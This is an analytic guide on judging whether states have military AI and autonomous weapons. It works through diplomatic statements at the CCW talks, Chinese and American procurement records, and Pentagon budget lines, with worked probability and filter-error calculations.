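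Israel wrote that existing law provides a sufficient framework for "any future use" of autonomous weapons and that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons. The submission doesn't define autonomous weapons, so "future" doesn't amount to a denial that Israel has them now. It said control is not an end in itself, though it may help commanders meet their legal duties. Israel also wants the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, and China insists on that word too. The word may matter in practice because it lets a government argue that a drone for destroying radars or empty vehicles is outside the subject. Several other states replied that lethality depends on how soldiers use a weapon, not on its design.

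Supporters of a treaty make exceptions as well. The Philippines wants "meaningful human control" as the standard for judging autonomous weapons, but says that automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences are not lethal autonomous weapons because they fire only at approaching aircraft and projectiles. Serbia errs in the other direction. It describes itself as a victim in 1999 of "similar autonomous weapons systems of only a slightly older generation", a description that would treat NATO's guided weapons of that year as closely related to lethal autonomous weapons.

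The State of Palestine's submission introduces the term "nominal human input" for an action after the weapon's activation that brings no new information or moral judgement to the attack, such as mindlessly pressing a key. Under the Palestinian definition, a weapon that requires only such a press is still autonomous. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, by contrast, denies autonomous attacks on the grounds that an operator has to push a button.

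Much depends on these words. A drone might circle above a road, recognise lorries with its camera and dive on one. One version might attack unless the operator calls it off, while another attacks only if the operator presses a key within two seconds.

| Whose terms | Attacks unless called off | Waits for a key press |
|---|---|---|
| The Red Cross's working definition (selects and engages targets without human intervention) | Autonomous weapon | Not one, since it needs a person |
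| State of Palestine | Autonomous weapon | Still one, if the press is mindless |
| Russia | Not one, if Moscow calls the drone ammunition | Not one |
| China's "unacceptable" class | Outside, since the operator can abort | Outside |

Russia or China could truthfully deny having an autonomous weapon if the suspected weapon falls outside its own definition of the term, so an analyst should check the weapon against that definition before giving the denial any weight.

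### Setting the words beside the weapons

Bode and colleagues made this comparison for China, Russia and the United States, which they chose as three of the largest developers of the technology. They treated what states design and use as evidence in its own right, on the theory that repeated practice gradually sets the standard of acceptable human control whether or not diplomats agree on one. They compared each state's GGE statements and working papers with its defence policies, spending and reported weapons. For China they also used what they saw at the meetings.

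The study found a gap in all three cases: China, Russia and the United States. China's delegation backed a ban on autonomous weapons but showed no great urgency about it, and no public Chinese law banned their development. Russia called the discussion "speculative" and "premature" because it said the weapons belonged to the future, while its experts cited experience with existing systems to praise the precision of autonomous functions. At home, in September 2022, the head of a new AI department in the Russian defence ministry claimed that almost all high-precision weapon models already contained AI. The United States moved from cautious interest in the talks towards stressing the benefits of autonomy as its worries about Chinese and Russian competition grew. The study concludes that none of the three positions amounts to support for meaningful regulation.

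The study is good evidence that official positions poorly describe what states are doing, but much weaker evidence that an analyst can infer a weapon from a position. All three states were already known to be developing the technology, and the study has no comparison group of states without it. Its information about the weapons comes largely from press reports and official claims, which have biases. The researchers also argue openly for new law, although their account of the American position, at least, matches what the US government has written.

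Russia's case tests the inference from a state's diplomatic position back to its weapons, because its weapons changed and its position hardly did. In papers from 2018 and 2021, Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and that existing highly automated systems did not belong in the debate. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, observers cited by Bode and colleagues described Russia's use of AI and autonomy there as minimal. By June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence was describing the AI inside Russia's V2U. Russia made much the same argument as before in its May 2024 submission, and its delegates did so again at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An analyst who inferred from the 2021 position that Russia had fielded AI weapons would have been too early, and could not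 have learned from the later wording when the weapons arrived.

### Why states oppose a treaty, and who writes the speeches

A state with no autonomous weapons may still oppose a ban. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) attributes great powers' reluctance to rivalry, competition in strategic technology, and the wish to preserve their status. A government with those motives wants to keep its options open whatever is in its arsenal today. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), noted that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. But those countries also have the most to gain from building such weapons later.

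States also change their positions for reasons unrelated to their weapons. Bode and colleagues listed Ireland and Belgium among the states that favoured a political or legal instrument other than a binding treaty. JURIST reported that by November 2026 both belonged to the seven-state group leading the push for a binding treaty. This gives little reason to think that either had scrapped a weapon. The US tone has changed as well. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which is evidence of new leadership, not of any particular system.

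Diplomats may leave out a secret programme in good faith because they do not know about it. But the United States says that delegations to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) routinely include people with military and technical experience, so ignorance is a more plausible explanation for a small mission's silence than for a large one's. Even a large delegation's technical experts may not be cleared to know about the programme. An odd exception in a written definition is stronger evidence than a spoken remark, because a defence ministry has probably checked the text.

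People who code states' positions also introduce errors. JURIST reported that the campaign's monitors had counted 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, but the campaign's headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A state can be open to negotiations without supporting the resulting instrument, and a table with a single yes-or-no column merges the two positions. In March 2026, Automated Decision Research could not assign a declared position to 5 of the 26 countries most active in the talks.

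Two people should therefore code the statements separately and measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 40 statements and decide whether the definition in each one leaves out the state's own weapons. Each answers yes ten times, and they agree on 32 statements, or 80%. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47, which is mediocre despite the 80% agreement. The coders need clearer rules before anyone draws conclusions from the table.

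### How much a statement should move the estimate

Opposition to a treaty is weak evidence that a state has fielded an autonomous weapon. The figures here are judgements, since Bode and colleagues did not set out to measure them, but the reasoning holds for other numbers. Suppose 80% of states that have fielded such a weapon withhold support for a treaty. Around a third of all UN members withhold it, by Automated Decision Research's count, so the share among states without such weapons might be 30%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

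The comparison is wrong, however, because most of those states are small and have no arms industry, whereas the analyst's prior is already based on states that resemble the one in question. Perhaps 60% of well-armed states without the weapon withhold support, so the ratio falls to 80 / 60, or 1.33. The probability then rises from 20% to 25%.

Repeating a position adds almost no evidence. Russia made at least ten interventions at the March 2026 session, and an analyst who treated ten speeches as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a 20% probability to 82%. The speeches express one position, so the analyst should count them once.

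Specific wording can justify a higher likelihood ratio. If a state adds an unusual exception to its definition, and the exception fits a weapon it is known to be testing, a ratio of about 2 seems fair, roughly the same as for the tender in the earlier example. Russia's exception for ammunition might justify that ratio for loitering munitions, but not a higher one, because the exception could simply be meant for mines and torpedoes. A change in wording that coincides with a weapon's trials also justifies about 2, provided that no election or new negotiating text explains it. An analyst should not multiply the two ratios if the exception and the change in wording came from the same ministry decision.

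A state's plain admission in Geneva that its armed forces operate a named system is worth 10 or more, because the speaker gives critics an argument and has little to gain from promoting the system. The use is then declared, so analysts no longer need to infer it.

A denial is weak evidence that a state does not have a weapon. If 90% of states without the weapon would deny having it and 70% of states with it would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 0.78, and a denial lowers a 20% probability that the state has the weapon to 16%. This applies only if the state's definition covers the weapon. China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons does not cover the CH-901, so if China denied having such weapons, the ratio for the CH-901 would be 1 and the probability would not change.

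## Searching procurement records

Armed forces that want to buy software have to tell companies what it should do. Many publish a tender, which invites bids, and later an award notice, which records the winner. These documents are usually more specific than diplomatic statements because officials write them to get a product. China named no autonomous weapon of its own to the United Nations in 2024, but it has published thousands of notices about the AI its armed forces want.

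In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published several studies of purchases by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Their study is a useful example because they describe most of their steps and acknowledge most of the weaknesses.

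### Finding the notices and saving them

The PLA's own procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025). American tenders appear on SAM.gov and awards on USAspending.gov. EU members advertise larger contracts on Tenders Electronic Daily, although EU law lets them withhold purchases that affect their essential security. None of these sites lists classified purchases.

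Analysts need to record which sites, dates and types of document they searched, because a gap in the collection can look like a trend. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, but a batch from January to April 2023 was missing. The study therefore compared only May to December of each year, and found 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, a rise of 20% (printed there as 16%, which looks like a mistake). Comparing whole years could have made the rise look as large as 75%.

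Procurement notices also disappear from the web. The requests behind the *Wish List* are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues cite no individual document, partly for that reason and partly because the material is sensitive. They invite readers to write to them with questions, but outsiders can't check the quotations themselves. CSET did release the data for an earlier study. Its *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains 343 award notices from 2020, which anyone can recount.

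The safest habit is to save each notice the day it appears, both in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine and in a local file with the date, web address and notice number. The analyst can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that lets others check whether the file was later edited. Collecting late can bias the sample, because officials may remove the most revealing notices first. But a missing page is weak evidence of concealment, because many sites routinely delete expired tenders.

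### Filtering for AI

CSET's researchers first searched for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm", to find candidate notices. They then classified each notice by the words in its title, using one list of terms that suggested AI and another that suggested otherwise. Separately, an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each notice with a written definition. The researchers accepted the result if the two classifications matched, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided.

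The definition covers any non-medical notice that "may involve" AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The 9,000 requests include virtual-reality equipment and data-management systems, so the figure is not a count of AI systems.

Keywords also produce errors. The list pointing away from AI contains "maintenance", "equipment" and the single character for electricity, which also begins the Chinese words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". The list pointing towards AI contains "recognition". A request for software to recognise electromagnetic signals could therefore match both lists. A human reader will probably resolve this conflict, but nobody reviews a notice that the keywords and the model both misclassify.

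Even a good filter can return many irrelevant notices when AI notices are rare. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 procurement notices concern AI. A filter that catches 90% of them finds 4,500 and misses 500. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 95,000, it adds 2,850 irrelevant notices. The analyst then receives 7,350 notices, of which only about 61% concern AI.

The same filter does much worse if AI is rarer:

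| Share of the 100,000 notices that concern AI | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged notices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 2,700 | 77% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 2,850 | 61% |
| 1% | 900 | 2,970 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 2,997 | 3% |

The PLA's website is probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top. At 25,000 notices a day, it would post about 18 million in two years, and a 3% error rate would produce 540,000 false alarms. CSET ended up with about 9,000 requests, so it must have started from a much smaller collection, had a far lower error rate, or both. The researchers checked a subset by hand but published no error rates.

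A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an analyst runs the 7,350 notices through another filter with the same accuracy and unrelated errors. It keeps 4,050 of the AI notices and about 86 of the others, so 98% of the final set is correct, although the two filters together miss 19% of all AI notices. But keywords and language models may both wrongly flag notices that contain a word like "intelligent". If the second filter keeps half of the notices that the first one wrongly flagged, 74% of the final set is correct.

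Analysts who know a filter's error rates can correct the total. If N is the number of notices, F the number flagged, r the share of AI notices the filter catches and f the share of other notices it wrongly flags, then:

true number of AI notices = (F − f × N) / (r − f)

In the example, (7,350 − 3,000) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 5,000. Uncorrected counts understate trends. If the true number rose 20%, from 5,000 to 6,000, the filter would return 8,220 notices instead of 7,350, a rise of 12%.

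An analyst can easily measure f by reading a random sample of flagged notices and counting how many are wrong. Measuring r is harder because the missed notices are among the discarded ones. Only about one discarded notice in 185 would concern AI, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five. That is too few for a precise estimate, since finding five would be consistent with a filter that catches anywhere from about 81% to 97% of AI notices.

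### Translating, merging and matching

The *Wish List* team translated the requests with the language model and checked the Chinese text of those they analysed. The original wording matters because a phrase can have both an ordinary and a military meaning. The Chinese for "target detection" is also the usual term for "object detection", a common function of camera software. Probasco and colleagues warn that some space requests with this phrase in the title may concern surveillance. The space requests also contained little detail, so the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or the ordinary mathematics of orbits. They kept the doubtful cases, so their findings on space are more likely than those on ships or submarines to include requests that do not involve AI.

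One purchase can produce several documents. A unit might announce a planned purchase, publish a tender, attract too few bidders and then ask for quotations. The 9,000 requests include all these kinds of document, and the published method describes no step for merging those from the same purchase, so the number of separate projects may be well below 9,000. Analysts can merge repeats by matching project number, purchasing unit and title, allowing for small changes in wording.

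The next task is to match each request to its award notice, which is the only way to show that the PLA bought a particular item. CSET's two studies don't attempt this. CSET has 9,000 requests and 2,857 award notices for the same two years, but analysts can't divide one total by the other to find the share of requests that led to a contract. Some awards relate to tenders from 2022, others fall in the missing months, and the PLA may never have published the rest.

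Award notices list suppliers, whose names also need merging. McFaul and colleagues found 439 organisations that had won at least two AI-related contracts. They read the organisations' websites and business registrations and credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent where the subsidiary named one, which left 338 organisations. State-owned enterprises such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won many of the contracts, and theirs averaged about $747,000. The researchers labelled 243 of the 338 "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that reported no state ownership. These won 764 contracts, averaging about $170,000.

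Self-reported ownership is a weak basis for calling a firm private, so analysts need other evidence to establish who really supplies a system. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote but still count the firm as nontraditional because they applied the same rule to every firm.

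Many award titles conceal the product. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for the design and verification of "a Certain Model Algorithm". The notice lists the supplier, date and price, but outsiders can only guess what the algorithm does.

### What the PLA asked for

Some PLA units requested decision-support software that gathers news, social media and business data, displays events on a map and predicts social unrest or political tension. Others wanted combat tools, including a system to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location and a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Many requests were for software to recognise submarines from sonar data. Probasco and colleagues link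 these to China's worry about American submarines, and the interest in decision support partly to the PLA's low opinion of its own officers' judgement.

These procurement requests are strong evidence of interest, but Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether any of them led to something that worked or that units adopted. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months, which suggests the projects were experimental.

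The collection is also a biased sample. The PLA apparently publishes these requests to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, so they cover only projects it was willing to describe publicly. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and had no access to classified documents. The lack of such requests does not show that the PLA had no AI projects for its missiles or submarines, which it would be least likely to advertise.

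Press coverage tends to treat requests for a technology as evidence that it is being developed. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a later article by the same CSET researchers, presents the documents as showing that China's military is developing drone swarms that can find targets and coordinate attacks. An award notice would be better evidence of development than a request.

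The tenders that mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models became popular in early 2025, are more specific. Baptista and Potkin (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for Reuters. They found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. Cheung and Lau found dozens over six months. The two counts are not independent, because both rely on PLA tenders and Cheung gave Reuters the results before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung had seen.

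A tender that names an AI model is better evidence than one for "intelligent" software, which could mean ordinary automation. But it doesn't show what the model will be used for. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and military offices could easily be doing the same. They also found that 100 Trust, which won one of the biggest PLA contracts in their study, had defence contracts only for AI hardware. Such contracts show that the buyer will have computers that can run a model, but not what the buyer will run on them.

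Chinese military researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Some praise its low demand for computing power, which would help on drones. Others report that its smaller model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, or object that the tests used small samples. This disagreement suggests that in mid-2025 the PLA was still deciding how far to trust the software, although Cheung and Lau say that some pilot projects had begun.

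A few cases show how far different documents can take a claim:

| Evidence | Stage it supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| PLA tender of November 2024 for AI robot dogs that scout together | Interest | An award; Reuters could not learn whether anyone fulfilled the tender |
| Award to iFlytek Digital for a decision-support system | Purchase | Delivery, and a unit that uses it |
| State-media pictures of armed robot dogs in drills | Testing | Whether the dogs did anything without an operator |
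| Flights by the Rocket Force's TB-001 drone around Japan and Taiwan | Use in operations, for the aircraft | Which AI functions it has, if any |

Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, sold the TB-001 drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known sales of a complete military system to the PLA by a firm outside the state-owned industry. Contracts helped identify Tengden as a supplier of AI-related goods, but the evidence that the PLA uses the TB-001 comes from the drone's flights.

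### American contracts

The American records are much easier to check. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, lists contracts with their official identifiers. The identifier for one contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System is W911QX24D0012. The first six characters identify the contracting office and the next two give the fiscal year, and anyone can look the number up.

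Procurement records list both the obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed, and the ceiling, which is the most it may spend under the contract. The figure in headlines is usually the ceiling.

| Contract | Obligated ($ million) | Ceiling ($ million) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Army-wide software agreement, 2025 | 71 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Palantir, Maven Smart System, 2024 | 293 | 1,275 | 23% |
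| Palantir, Army Vantage data platform, 2019 | 550 | 571 | 96% |
| Anduril, augmented-reality headsets, 2025 | 139 | 22,000 | 0.6% |

A low share may only mean that a contract is new, but even a very large contract can fail to produce a usable product. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to equip soldiers with headsets that combine augmented reality and AI. Toh and Ayoub report that the partnership produced no effective prototype, and in 2025 the Army transferred the work to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Ordinary soldiers still did not have the headsets at that point.

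American figures also depend heavily on how the analyst searches. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counted federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. It found 472 over about 63 months in its first study, 489 over about 20 months in its second and 1,743 over about 30 months in its third, so the monthly rate rose from roughly 7 to 24 to 58. Use of AI surely grew, but some of the rise may come from officials and suppliers writing "AI" where they once wrote "analytics". The method also misses AI contracts whose descriptions use neither term. Toh and Ayoub summarise the purpose of the $10 billion Palantir agreement as providing "commercial software solutions", a phrase that a search for "AI" would miss.

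Searching by supplier avoids that problem, but a supplier's total can include more than AI. Palantir's defence revenue was $903 million in fiscal 2025, and its government contracts include one that the Coast Guard signed in 2020 to help manage the COVID-19 pandemic. Searching a single purchasing route gives a far smaller figure. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won $27 million through one simplified method for buying commercial technology, which was 40% of all unclassified spending by that method and about 3% of Palantir's defence revenue.

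The number of contracts can fall while use grows. In 2025 the US Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one, so an analyst counting contracts would have seen a sharp drop. American records also have gaps. Toh and Ayoub could not find how much the government had obligated under a Special Operations Command contract worth up to $463 million, and defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify all their spending on AI. Budget documents sometimes show a programme's funding when the contracts do not.

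### AI that the notices miss

Armed forces often acquire AI through purchases that nobody would label as AI. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that it may arrive inside a new vehicle or aircraft, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many systems share. They divide a typical purchase into six phases, from identifying a need to reviewing the result, but note that with software the phases often overlap and repeat. An army may therefore be using an early version while still negotiating the contract for the next one.

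Cloud services are the hardest purchases to interpret. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a shared cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and has awarded about $1 billion of work under it. Analysts can tell from the public record that the military bought storage and computing power, but not whether a particular server holds a payroll database or runs a model that picks out vehicles in drone video.

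The army could receive a new targeting function through a software update delivered under a maintenance contract, and the search would probably miss it. CSET's list of words pointing away from AI includes "maintenance", so a notice for "maintenance of a certain command system" would fail the keyword test. The language model would probably classify the notice as irrelevant too, because nothing in the text mentions AI.

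AI supplied through a subcontract can appear in procurement records under another company's name. Toh and Ayoub report that the military can reach Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Anthropic also had its own agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 to develop prototypes, so a search for the company's name would find that agreement, but not necessarily the contract through which a given unit uses Claude. Similarly, the software company Applied Intuition led a successful entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, with plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. A search for OpenAI in the contract data might not find this use. The Air Force Research Laboratory had the same difficulty when it tried to find every use of Claude.

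The method works even less well for Russia and Ukraine. Since 2017 the Russian government has let its defence ministry and security services keep purchases off the public portal. The public learned about the AI in Russia's V2U drone from Ukrainian military intelligence, not from a contract. Ukraine has an open purchasing system, Prozorro, but wartime rules allow the military to buy most weapons without publishing the contract. Foreign suppliers also send drones directly, and donated equipment may not appear in any Ukrainian tender. Toh and Ayoub mention autonomous drones from American start-ups, for example.

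These differences affect how much an analyst can infer from an empty search. Suppose a public tender for a certain kind of American AI weapon would appear 60% of the time if the military had bought it, and a similar tender would appear 20% of the time if it had not. Finding no tender then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which halves the odds that the military bought the weapon. For a Russian weapon, the two figures might be 3% and 1%. The ratio is then 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98, so finding no tender barely changes the odds.

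### Job advertisements, trade shows and company filings

Suppliers' job advertisements can help show whether a contract award led to a working system. They are useful because companies write them to recruit engineers rather than to impress military customers. CSET has used job postings to work out where Chinese AI research is concentrated, and McFaul and colleagues cite Jiangsu and Guangdong as leading centres. An advertisement for technicians to support a named product at a military base would be good evidence that the product has been fielded. An advertisement for computer-vision engineers with an interest in defence would be much weaker evidence, since firms also recruit for contracts they only hope to win.

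Listed companies have to publish accounts. PIESAT, a satellite-data company on the Shanghai stock exchange, advertises automatic target recognition and won a PLA contract worth about $573,000 for an AI system to analyse large amounts of data. An analyst can compare its advertising with its annual reports to see whether sales to the state are growing and whether the company lists the product as a source of income. Unlisted firms publish less. China requires them to register the capital that shareholders have promised to invest, which the shareholders may not have paid in yet. McFaul and colleagues call registered capital an imperfect sign of a firm's maturity.

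Trade-show and marketing claims deserve the most scepticism. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted the launch, and news organisations then reported it. The company, the officials and the news reports all repeated one claim, which came from people who wanted the vehicle to look impressive. The launch is good evidence that Norinco wants buyers to associate its vehicles with DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence that the language model does any of the driving.

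Arithmetic can expose an exaggerated claim. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team would need 48 hours. The team would then have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds, so either it was large or each assessment was trivial. The computer would have about five milliseconds per scenario, so a fast conventional simulation, not a language model, probably did most of the computation. Reuters could not verify the claim.

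Analysts can discount a company's claim according to what the company would lose if it were false. A company risks little by exaggerating in a brochure, but a false statement in a stock-exchange filing can bring fines and lawsuits. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a firm has sold working target-recognition software to an army. Perhaps 80% of firms that had done so would advertise such software, but so would 50% of similar firms that had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the brochure raises the estimate only to 29%. A filing that reports income from the product might appear in 40% of true cases and 5% of false ones. That ratio is 8, so the filing would raise the estimate from 20% to 67%. The percentages are guesses, but the difference between a brochure and a filing would remain large under most reasonable changes to them.

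Goussac and Boulanin write that hype can obscure what AI products do, and they want ministries to keep enough technical staff to test suppliers' claims independently. An army without such staff may buy a product that doesn't work, so even a genuine contract is only modest evidence that the army has the capability.

Some firms instead play down their military work. In 2019 the United States put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the listed organisations. Most of the nontraditional vendors in McFaul and colleagues' data are not under American sanctions and presumably want to avoid them. A company may therefore describe its military customers on its Chinese website but not on its English one. Analysts should read and archive both versions, because a difference between them, or a customer list that disappears after a contract award, can be more informative than the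 company's marketing material.

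## Tracing AI through defence budgets

A defence budget shows what a government plans to spend, so it can reveal the size of an effort even when the contracts are vague or missing. The American budget is the best one to learn on because the Pentagon publishes thousands of pages of detail every year.

### How an American budget is built

The president sends Congress a request for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. Congress then passes two separate laws, one that authorises programmes and one that provides the money. The request divides the money into accounts with different legal purposes. These are the fiscal 2026 amounts from the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025):

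| Account | Request ($ billion) | What it pays for | AI that may be inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 194.7 | Soldiers' pay | Operators of AI systems |
| Operation and maintenance | 339.5 | Current operations, repairs, civilian salaries | Software licences, cloud services |
| Procurement | 153.3 | Weapons and upgrades to them | Software delivered with a drone or missile |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 142.0 | New technology and prototypes | Most projects with AI in their names |
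| Construction and family housing | 18.9 | Buildings | Data centres |

Officials expected another $113.3 billion that year from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

Each account contains many lines, and each research line has a code. The code for the Pentagon's main drone effort is 0604539D8Z, in which 06 stands for research, 04 for prototypes, and D8Z for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In documents called justification books, officials explain what they did with each line's money last year and what they plan to do next. The Department of War keeps budget documents online for every year back to 1998, so an analyst can often follow a line by its code after its title has changed.

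The titles of budget lines are a poor guide to what they fund. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly computing centres. The table of budget lines in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides this money into three parts. Only $4.2 billion is in a line with AI in its title. Another $12.3 billion is in the Defense Information Systems Agency's operating funds, on a line that also pays for repairs to the agency's buildings. The remaining $29.5 billion is under "Major Equipment, OSD", which also includes $1 billion for a national investment fund. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* correctly described the labelled line as new, but the whole request is about 11 times as large.

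The purpose of other lines is secret. The same table includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" in a research line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations. The public explanation is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", and the details are classified. An outsider knows the amount and that it is for AI, but not what the AI does. Elsewhere, the budget books have lines titled "Classified Programs", with a sum and no description.

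AI spending is hardest to isolate when the AI is built into a weapon, because a drone's budget also pays for wings, engines and spare parts. GAO found in 2022 that 17 of the Pentagon's 88 major weapon programmes had clearly identified AI projects, among them the MQ-9 drone and a light army truck.

### Following the drone effort for three years

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. She put its cost at about $500 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, most of it in the budget lines of existing programmes. In late 2025 the Pentagon renamed the effort and moved it to Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026).

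| Fiscal year | Name | Amount | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Replicator | About $500 million | Mostly other programmes' lines |
| 2026 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million | The new group's budget |
| 2027 (request) | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | One research line, all from reconciliation |

The last step is a 237-fold increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggested it was the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Bloomberg called the office the Defense Autonomous Working Group, so a search for either name alone would miss part of the record. It gave the office's budget as $54.6 billion. The extra $1 billion is probably ordinary annual funding, since Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most, but not all, of the money depends on reconciliation.

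A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", from purchases to training and maintenance. Officials describe it as a multi-year investment. Spread over five years, it would come to about $10.7 billion a year.

The money is not all for drones either. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters it was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Yet $14.4 billion, more than a quarter, is for defences against drones. Another $13.5 billion is for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. The part that most clearly pays for autonomy software, "collaborative autonomy", is $4.5 billion.

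The wider category is more useful for comparing years, although it has a short history. Fiscal 2026 was the first year in which the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section, a senior official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) puts the request at $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", including money from reconciliation. The equivalent figure in the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) is $54.0 billion for fiscal 2027. It overlaps with the drone effort, which officials call Drone Dominance:

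| Fiscal 2027 request ($ billion) | Inside Drone Dominance | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 39.2 | 14.8 | 54.0 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| Total | 53.6 | 21.0 | 74.6 |

Outside Drone Dominance, spending on autonomous systems would grow from $13.4 billion to $14.8 billion, or about 10%, if officials defined the category the same way in both years. The table also shows that the drone group would not control "all unmanned efforts".

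Adding the three headline figures of $53.6 billion, $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion gives $128.2 billion, which is 72% too high. Inconsistent labels make this mistake easy. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", whereas the longer book lists the same amount for defences against drones. One label may be wrong, or two similar sums may have been rounded to the same figure.

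Tracing the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, is harder. Congress authorised $250 million for Project Maven, the programme behind it, in fiscal 2021. GAO's auditors learned that an Army target-recognition project got about 70% of its money from Maven and the rest from a tactical radio programme, so neither budget gave the project's full cost. GAO also reported that officials planned at the time to move Maven's imagery work by fiscal 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose detailed budget is secret, and keep the rest in the Pentagon through fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. This request and the 2021 authorisation cover different things, so the ninefold difference between them doesn't measure Maven's growth.

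### Giving a range instead of one number

In the fiscal 2026 budget book, officials gave no total for AI, which they described as "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system". A year later they requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect the armed forces' sensors and commanders. The four parts they listed add up to only $57.3 billion.

With boundaries this loose, an analyst should publish a low and a high figure and say what each includes. For fiscal 2027:

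| What the analyst counts | Full request ($ billion) | Without Drone Dominance and the computing centres ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, and AI added to existing systems and office work | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Everything the Pentagon grouped under AI and joint command | 58.5 | 12.5 |
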